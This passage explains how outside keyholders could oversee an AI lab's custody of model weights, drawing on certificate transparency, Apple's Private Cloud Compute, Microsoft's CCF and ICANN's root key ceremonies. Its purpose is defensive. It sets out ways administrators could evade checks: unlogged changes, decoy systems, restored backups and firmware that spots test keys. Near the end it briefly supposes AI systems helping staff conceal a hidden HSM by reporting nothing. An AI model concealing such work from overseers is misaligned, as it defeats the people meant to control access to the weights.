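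The logs showed that Symantec's first count was wrong, but its own second audit produced the large numbers. Chrome's policy then called for logging only extended-validation certificates, which involve extra checks on the website's owner. Sleevi said that logging the other certificates might have revealed the problem sooner. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. It also told Symantec to have an outside auditor check whether anybody could have altered or deleted entries in the company's internal audit log.

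Symantec fired an undisclosed number of employees over the test certificates, according to Boing Boing (2017). In January 2017, an independent researcher found evidence of further problems. The Chrome team then proposed removing trust in Symantec's existing certificates, as Tune The Web's *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec* describes, and Symantec strongly objected.

The most useful lesson for a custody log is that Symantec failed to count its own mistakes even after a warning and an audit, while outsiders with a copy of the log could correct it within minutes. A custody log would be far easier to check, because an outsider knows whether she approved a change, but somebody would still have to read it.

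### Devices that refuse unlogged changes

If a log only reports changes, a dishonest administrator can make a change and leave out the entry. Google's rule for Symantec reduced this risk by making logging a condition of use, since Chrome could show a warning for any new Symantec certificate that didn't comply. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* says that browsers and other clients are expected to eventually refuse every certificate that isn't in a log.

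An HSM could treat the custody configuration the same way. Before adopting a new one, it would check that:

- the signatures satisfy the rules it currently follows;
- an inclusion proof connects the entry to a signed head;
- enough witnesses have signed that head;
- the effective date has arrived.

If any check failed, the HSM would keep its current configuration, so an administrator could not change the quorum without the change being visible. The HSM would need to store only the witnesses' public keys, the latest head and its current configuration. The lab would probably have to commission special firmware for this, and the log would have to include the approved measurement of that firmware, because otherwise an update could remove the checks.

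According to Sachde, browsers accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate and don't check that each one is in the log. They require two promises, so one dishonest log operator isn't enough to deceive them. Browsers have to open pages quickly, but a custody HSM changes its configuration a few times a month at most, so it can wait for full proof of inclusion.

The HSM could still be out of date. If entry 41 replaced an untrustworthy outsider, the lab could restart an HSM that had been offline since entry 40 and use the outsider's old approval rights. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe two ways to prevent such rollbacks. Entries can expire and require renewal, or the log can issue a recent receipt proving that nothing newer has replaced an entry. If the HSM required a receipt less than a day old for each decryption, an old configuration would stop working within a day. The whole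 system would also stop working if the log or its witnesses were unavailable for more than a day.

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose a public log of all the code used in services that run in protected memory. The log checks each new program against automatic policies before registering it. The researchers don't expect people to review every update first, because cloud services often update weekly and urgent patches can't wait. Auditors can investigate later and identify whoever signed any harmful code.

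That is a reasonable compromise for frequent updates, and the risk of exposure may deter companies that value their reputations. It protects model weights less, because an auditor who identifies the culprit a month later can't get the copied weights back. A custody system should therefore combine the log with approval and a waiting period for changes of authority.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

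Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes an enforced log that protects users' data when Apple's servers process their AI requests. Apple promised to publish every production version of the server software and record it in an append-only log (quoted in Willison, 2024). If Apple installed an unlisted version on a server, users' devices would not send data to it, because they require an attestation that the server is running publicly listed software.

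Outsiders can inspect much of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that check the log's consistency, download each release, and run it on a Mac. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple also released the code that performs the check on users' devices. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, unless the relevant updates become available sooner. In a custody system, that delay would be long enough to use a harmful version and withdraw it before anyone could examine it.

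Apple has since extended the system to servers in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware or key on which all the other checks depend. Because the vendors are independent, one dishonest or hacked vendor could not fake a report alone. The lab's outsiders could ask for the same two features, which would address fake HSMs and stolen attestation keys. Apple says that its own deployment will reach the full set of protections only gradually.

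Apple alone approves the software that Private Cloud Compute runs, and also makes the devices that check the log. A customer can find out what software Apple has approved but can't block it. In shared custody, the closest equivalent of the customer's phone is the verifier that an outsider runs on her own equipment. Before she helped with a decryption, the verifier could check that the requesting machine's code and configuration were in the log.

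### Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework

Microsoft's open-source Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) comes closer to shared custody because it combines the log with voting. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) separates the operators, who run the machines, from the members, who govern the service. At the lab, the administrators would be the operators and the five keyholders would be the members. The members don't have to trust the operators with the data, but they do have to trust the processors' protected memory, and therefore the processors' manufacturers.

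A program called the constitution contains the voting rules. A member signs a proposal, such as one to add a member or approve new code, and the others sign votes for or against it. The proposal and votes go into the ledger unencrypted so auditors can read them, while other data can stay encrypted. The machines regularly sign the root of a Merkle tree over the whole ledger and can issue receipts that anyone can verify offline.

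By default, a proposal passes with a strict majority, which is three of the five members. The lab would need one outsider to agree, as it does for a decryption. But the members can write a different constitution that gives some of them a veto or requires more votes for certain actions. They could require two outsiders to approve any change to the membership, the approved code or the constitution. The constitution could also let one member who is also an operator add machines alone, so the outsiders need to read it before the service starts.

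An accepted proposal normally takes effect at once. In Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*, for example, a proposal to replace the key that encrypts the ledger takes effect immediately after the deciding vote. A waiting period would have to be part of the constitution.

Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* shows how a service with three machines, called nodes, moves to new code:

1. The members vote to add the new code's measurement to the trusted list.
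2. The operators start three new nodes with that code, and the members vote to trust them. The service now has six nodes.
3. The members vote to retire the old nodes, and the operators shut them down.
4. If necessary, the members vote to update the constitution or the application.
5. The members vote to remove the old measurement from the list.

Existing nodes reject any new node whose code is not on the list, so the ledger enforces the list as well as recording it. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* lists separate proposals for trusted security policies and trusted measurements on AMD processors, and the outsiders would have to watch both. They would also have to watch the application, because members can replace one written in JavaScript without the code upgrade procedure. The application's behaviour can therefore change while the approved measurement stays the same. The vote to replace the application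 is in the ledger, but an outsider who checks only attestation reports could miss it.

CCF has a separate quorum for recovery. Howard and colleagues use Shamir's method to split the key that unlocks the ledger's private data, and store the encrypted shares in the ledger. The members can set the recovery threshold to any number from one to the number of members with recovery shares. If the lab keeps its wrapping key in the private data and the threshold is two, the lab's two employees could combine their shares outside the service and read the wrapping key from a copy of the ledger, without a vote or a new entry. The recovery threshold must therefore be at least as high as the quorum for decryption.

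An append-only ledger also preserves old encrypted shares. After the members raise the threshold from two to three, two members who kept their old private keys could still decrypt the old shares and read the earlier data. A vote to replace the ledger's key protects only later entries. If the wrapping key was ever in a ledger with too low a threshold, the lab should replace that key and encrypt the weights again.

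If most of the nodes fail, the members can rebuild the service from a single copy of the ledger. The rebuilt service has a new identity, so its users can see that a recovery happened. But recent entries may be lost if the surviving copy is incomplete. An outsider who kept a copy of the ledger, or a receipt for the missing entry, could show what had disappeared.

Microsoft hired the security company IOActive to examine a transparency service built on CCF. After seven weeks of work, IOActive found the design robust (*Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment*, 2025). The service must record code upgrades in the ledger before it can run them, but this enforcement depends on the checking code being correct. One of IOActive's four findings affected security. Because of a typing error, CCF didn't check attestation data completely correctly. Microsoft has fixed the error.

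The review did not cover the hardware or the start-up of the service. IOActive warns that anyone who starts the service with compromised hardware and software could later make malicious changes that look legitimate. A lab that created the service alone could do this.

Microsoft is withdrawing Azure Managed CCF, the service that would let a lab rent this system with its own voting rules. Microsoft directs customers to Azure confidential ledger, a managed log that also runs on CCF. CCF is still open source, so a lab could run it on its own machines.

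### Actions that create no entry

A custody log records changes to who can use the wrapping key. If an engineer copied decrypted weights from a machine's memory, the custody configuration would not change, so the log would be complete and fully signed but would not show the copying. It also would not show an unencrypted copy that the lab kept from training.

Ordinary use of a system can also go unrecorded. CCF doesn't log requests that only read data, so the lab's program could look up the data key and send it to a machine for decryption without leaving an entry in the ledger. To prevent this, the program would have to log each release before sending the key, and the outsiders would have to check its code to confirm that it does.

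A second system is harder to deal with, because two employees could restore a backup onto an HSM that does not check the log, while the original HSM and its log carry on as before. Enforcement helps only if the wrapping key can never enter such an HSM. Each HSM would have to refuse to load the key unless the log listed that HSM's identity, and only HSMs with that rule could be able to read the backup. The restored copy would then need a log entry before it could start, and it would still require three approvals. A recovery key that opens the backup on an ordinary computer would defeat this, because the computer could release the wrapping key without checking the log.

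## Who would notice a change, and soon enough to act?

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the company that uses it. Millions of devices rely on that address to look up websites. Someone who had one of the certificates and could intercept users' traffic could have impersonated Cloudflare's service to those whose software trusted Fina. The certificates were in public logs, but the first public report came about eighteen months after the first certificate was issued.

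Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice, because it runs public certificate logs and warns customers about suspicious certificates for their domains. But the company admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that its system sent no alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also didn't filter other alerts well enough for staff to keep up with them, so it hadn't switched on alerts for all its own domains. Two people reported the problem to Cloudflare directly on 2 and 3 September 2025, but staff misjudged both reports.

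On 3 September, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed three of the faulty Fina certificates on a public mailing list. Cloudflare's team saw a mailing-list report that morning and declared an incident 69 minutes later. By evening, Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, was blocking the certificates. By the next day, other readers of the list had found more.

Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse but could not verify Fina's account. It called the detection "a lucky one" because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and most software that looks up addresses doesn't require certificates to be in a log.

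A custody log would have far fewer entries, but each of the three outsiders in the example might assume another was reading it. They should agree on who reads it and when, and who takes over during holidays.

### Checks an outsider can make

An outsider can read the log to see what the lab has recorded, but she has to compare that record with the machines to find out whether it is true.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
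|---|---|---|
| Compare the live configuration with the log | A lowered quorum or an unlisted keyholder | A change that administrators reverse before the check |
| Match decryptions to approvals | A decryption that no outsider approved, or an approval that an outsider never gave | Decryptions on another HSM, and further use of weights that are already decrypted |
| Count HSMs and encrypted copies | A missing backup, or an HSM that isn't in the log | Anything in a place the inspectors don't know about |
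| Send a request that is one approval short | A lowered quorum, or code that ignores it | Rules that administrators tighten for the test, and routes through recovery |

For the first check, the outsider requests a fresh signed report of each HSM's custody configuration and compares it with the latest log entry. Each HSM should also have a counter of configuration changes that nobody can turn back. Suppose the counter stood at 41 last week, the log shows no changes since then, and the counter now stands at 43. Somebody has made two unlogged changes, perhaps lowering the quorum and then restoring it. This check works only if the firmware reports accurately, so she also has to check its code.

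In the second check, the outsiders compare the HSM's decryption count with their own records of what they approved. Every decryption needs approval from at least one outsider, so if the three gave six, five and four approvals last month, the HSM should have performed no more than 15 decryptions. If it reports 17, at least two had no outside approval. A total of 15 or fewer doesn't show that every decryption was approved, because two outsiders may have approved the same request, so they should also match each decryption to a signed request. This can also reveal a stolen login, because an outsider may find her name on a request she doesn't recognize.

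Counting is much more useful for HSMs than for encrypted files. Anyone can copy a file without leaving a trace on the original, so the number of copies the lab reports is only a minimum. HSMs are physical objects with serial numbers, so the outsiders can compare the lab's list with the manufacturer's sales records, if the lab authorizes the manufacturer to share them. For rented HSMs, they would need the cloud company's billing records.

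The fourth check should use the two lab employees' approvals, the combination the quorum is supposed to block. The outsiders can ask the HSM to decrypt a test data key that protects no weights. If the HSM wrongly accepts, they have found the fault without exposing the model. They should choose the time themselves, test every HSM, and repeat the test after each firmware update. Harmful code could still recognize the test key and refuse to decrypt it while accepting requests for the real one. Occasionally testing with the real data key would catch this, but if the HSM accepted the request, the lab's machine would receive the key to the weights.

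### A decoy for the inspectors

The lab could also pass all four checks with a decoy, a properly configured system that it shows to inspectors while another system does the real work.

An inspector can make this harder by connecting the HSMs she inspects to the model that customers use. She picks some of the accelerators running the model and requests an attestation from each, showing which key release started it. She then looks for that release in the records of the HSMs she has inspected. If a tenth of the lab's accelerators got their key from a hidden HSM and she picked 20 at random, the chance of missing all of that tenth would be 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If she picked 50, it would be about 0.005.

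The inspector has to choose which buildings to check from a list the lab gives her, so she can't choose one the lab leaves off. Electricity bills, equipment purchases and cloud invoices could reveal a missing building, though a small group of machines might not stand out among thousands. She can show that the system in front of her can decrypt the model and follows the rules, but not that it is the only system that can decrypt the model.

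### How ICANN looks after the internet's root key

The closest working model of outside oversight is the one for the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns website names into network addresses. Digital signatures let software check that nobody has altered an entry, and the chain of signatures starts with a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the directory, runs the key through an affiliate and a team called IANA. ICANN therefore controls the buildings and the hardware security modules (HSMs), just as a lab would control its own.

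According to ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), using the key takes at least seven people in four roles:

- a ceremony administrator and an internal witness, who enter the safe room together;
- two safe controllers, who open the safes;
- three of seven crypto officers, who activate the HSM.

The seven crypto officers are the keyholders, and none of them may be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate, or Verisign, the company that maintains the directory's central file. Nobody can hold two roles, and auditors can't take part in controlling the key. Restoring the master key that protects the backups requires five people from a separate group of seven outsiders, so recovery needs more outside consent than everyday use does.

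ICANN chose these numbers so that the chance of a group colluding would be less than one in a million if 5 percent of people are dishonest. But that estimate assumes people decide independently. If the administrator, the witness and the two safe controllers all obeyed an order from ICANN's management, only the crypto officers would be left to stop them. At the same 5 percent rate, the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about one in 270. The chance that at least five of the seven recovery shareholders are dishonest is about one in 166,000.

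The crypto officers normally meet four times a year to sign the next three months' keys. IANA publishes a script for each ceremony and streams it live, and staff examine the logs afterward. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) sets out separate roles for internal, external and staff witnesses. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), each recovery shareholder must prove once a year that she still has her share. If staff lose track of a device carrying a new key between buildings, they must treat that key as compromised and never use it. The policy also prints the single PIN used for all the crypto officers' smartcards, so protection depends on who can get hold of the cards.

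Those cards are in safe deposit boxes in ICANN's own building, and the crypto officers take home only the keys to the boxes. Two incidents in 2020 showed the practical effect of this arrangement.

On 11 February, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff found that the lock on a safe had failed. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reports that a locksmith needed 20 hours to drill it open, while staff took turns guarding the room. IANA announced the fault the next day in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). Once the safe was open, Davies (2020) gave the new time and a link to the live stream in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*.

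Two months later, the pandemic kept the crypto officers from travelling. IANA considered drilling open three of their deposit boxes. Instead, four officers posted their keys to California in tamper-evident bags, which were to stay sealed until the officers could watch the opening by video. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes how staff there stood in for them. ICANN's board approved the plan.

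ICANN's staff could physically get at the cards without the crypto officers. The key is protected because they would find it very hard to do so secretly, since a drilled lock is easy to see and ICANN records everyone who enters. A lab could adopt the same arrangement, but the outsiders would need their own copies of the recordings and someone to review them.

The April ceremony also produced nine months of signatures instead of three, because nobody knew when the crypto officers could meet again. During those months, ICANN could have kept the directory running without asking the officers, which weakened their power to refuse. ICANN now requires Verisign's consent and approval from executives at both organizations before anyone signs that far ahead. It also holds back the extra signatures until they are within 180 days of expiring.

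The equivalent in a lab would be asking an outsider to approve a year of decryptions before she goes on sabbatical. She should refuse, or limit her approval to particular machines and dates.

The crypto officers have no vote on the rules. A committee of representatives from ICANN and its affiliate can amend them, and it decides alone whether a change is important enough to announce beforehand. In a disaster, management can approve departures from the normal procedures. IANA (2026) reported its sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without an exception, which is a good record, but an audit against ICANN's rules doesn't assess whether ICANN should be able to change those rules alone.

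Misuse of the root key would also be easier to detect. A false signature is useful only if somebody's software receives it, and the recipient could keep a copy as evidence. A lab can decrypt its own weights without sending anything to outsiders.

### How long a change should wait

At worst, the lab logs a harmful change just after an outsider has checked. She finds it at her next check and then needs time to respond, so the rule for the waiting period is:

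waiting period > checking interval + response time

If she checks every week and needs three days to respond, the waiting period must be longer than ten days. Two weeks would leave four days to spare. To allow for one missed check, the waiting period would have to be longer than 17 days.

The three outsiders can shorten this by checking on different days. If one checks on Monday, another on Wednesday and the third on Friday, the longest gap between checks is three days, and a waiting period of just over six days is enough. If one of them is away, the gap can reach five days, and the waiting period must exceed eight. This works only if whoever finds a problem tells the other two immediately.

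Response time starts when the evidence arrives, even if nobody understands it yet. At Cloudflare, about 30 hours passed after the first direct report before the team took up the problem. The outsiders also need time to reach each other, get an explanation from the lab, and cancel the change. They should rehearse these steps and use the time they take to estimate their response time.

The DNS root key has had a waiting period on a much larger scale. Many of the computers that check DNS signatures update their trusted keys automatically under an internet standard, RFC 5011. As APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains, these computers must wait at least 30 days before trusting a new root key, so that each one receives the key at least twice in properly signed data. ICANN can't shorten that period by changing a setting on its own machines, because other people's computers enforce it.

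The latest change of root key took far longer than 30 days. ICANN needed a new key because it was moving to new HSMs. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, ICANN published the key in the directory on 11 January 2025 and planned to start using it alone on 11 October 2026. By that date, more than 95 percent of the systems that report their status had adopted it. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that ICANN switched on schedule but was still assessing reports of some affected systems. The old key remains available for revocation on 11 January 2027. Anyone who saw a problem with the new key had 21 months to raise it before ICANN relied on it.

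A waiting period doesn't help with changes that bypass the log, such as a second HSM built from a backup. Protection then depends on how soon somebody finds the change after it takes effect. A quarterly audit finds a lasting change after about 45 days on average, and 90 days at most. Weekly checks reduce the average to three and a half days. In either case the administrators could use the weights within minutes, so frequent checks limit how long the abuse lasts but don't prevent it.

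### Changes that can't wait

Urgent patches and replacements for failed HSMs can't wait two weeks. ICANN partly avoids this problem by keeping signatures in reserve. If it permanently lost the root key, Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures, slightly more than the minimum 30 days' notice users would get to install a new key. A lab could similarly keep spare HSMs that the outsiders have already approved. It could then replace a failed HSM the same day and put the next spare through the full waiting period.

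A reserve is less useful when somebody has stolen a key. ICANN must be able to publish an emergency replacement within 48 hours. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), the committee that controls the rules also decides whether an incident justifies using it. If a lab's leadership had the same power, it could declare an emergency whenever it wanted to avoid the wait.

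The outsiders can limit this by agreeing in advance on what an emergency permits. Stopping an HSM or withdrawing a faulty program could take effect at once, because neither lets anyone new decrypt the weights. A security patch could also skip the wait if at least one outsider approved it and all three heard about it the same day. The patch would expire after ten days unless it received the normal approvals. However, harmful code could copy the data key on the first day, and the patch's expiry wouldn't undo that. Any outsider who approves a patch should therefore have a technical reviewer on call.

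The lab should not be able to lower the quorum or add a keyholder, even in an emergency. If several keyholders become unreachable, approved deputies can take their places. The keyholders should choose those deputies under the normal rules, long before anyone needs them.

### Who could do the checking now?

The outsiders might not have the skill or time to do all this themselves. Several groups could help, but none of their roles clearly includes key custody.

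Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to have outside evaluators work inside their companies. This would help, because an evaluator might hear about an unusual HSM or an unexplained urgent change. But evaluators mainly study what models can do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists three functions that an industry group gives to outside assessors: confirming that a lab's own evaluations are sound, testing the lab's claims with independent methods, and adding to its capacity. An assessor could do all three without learning who can decrypt the weights.

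Hurel and colleagues also describe six types of access for evaluators, from sending a model questions to examining its internals and the computers it runs on. In their framework, which Google supported, they treat this access as a security risk and recommend ways to control it. The concern is legitimate, since an evaluator who can read the weights could leak them. But an evaluator checking custody needs only the configuration, the log, the HSMs' signed reports and the records of key releases. None of these contains the weights, so a lab could share them with much less risk.

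The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. Key custody could count as an internal control, but an auditor will probably check it only if the contract requires it. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028. If auditors there check whether a lab follows its own safety policy, they will examine the quorum only if the policy commits the lab to one. The outsiders should therefore ask the lab to include the shared arrangement and the rules for changing it in its published policy.

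Auditors also lack an agreed method. In a list of work the field still has to do, collected by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. Several contributors to the paper work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, and they disclose that the company could benefit. Still, an auditor could start with the four checks above, which need little new research.

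Employees can find things that no outsider would know to look for. An inspector may not see a second HSM in an unfamiliar cloud account, but somebody had to order it, configure it and restore the backup. Suppose five employees know about it and each independently has a 0.1 chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 0.41. If two employees do the work with the help of AI systems that report nothing, that chance falls to 0.19.

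The lab can improve these chances by giving staff a contractual right to contact the outside keyholders directly. It should also tell its engineers what an authorized custody change looks like. An engineer who has never seen the rules may restore a backup on a manager's instructions without realizing anything is wrong.

### What to do about an unexplained change

Many unexplained changes will turn out to be mistakes. If the outsiders reacted to each one by trying to shut down the lab's model, the lab would soon look for a way to get rid of them. They can start with steps that they could reverse the next day:

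1. The outsider who finds the change saves the signed report, the latest head of the log and her own approval records on equipment the lab doesn't control.
2. She telephones the other two outsiders, and they compare what each of them sees. If the change is still waiting to take effect, they cancel it.
3. All three stop approving decryptions and configuration changes. If even one continues, the lab still has its three votes.
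4. They ask the lab for a written explanation within a day, along with a fresh report from every HSM.
5. If the explanation doesn't fit the evidence, they inform the lab's board, its auditor and any regulator with authority over it.
6. They resume approvals only after the lab has corrected the problem and, with the outsiders taking part, replaced any keys that may have leaked.

The lab should agree to these steps when the arrangement begins, so that nobody can later call the refusal a breach of contract. The agreement should also allow the outsiders to make a public statement if the lab's board does nothing.

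The three outsiders shouldn't delete their key shares in protest. If all three did so in a split-key design, they would permanently lock the lab out of its stored weights. If the lab had a secret copy, only the outsiders would lose anything.

Refusing approvals puts pressure on the lab gradually, because the model keeps running until the lab has to restart machines, add capacity or renew an expired approval.

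A refusal can also expose a route to the weights that the outsiders' checks missed. If the lab starts the same model in a new data centre while all three outsiders are refusing, and none of them approved that decryption earlier, the lab must have another way to get the weights.
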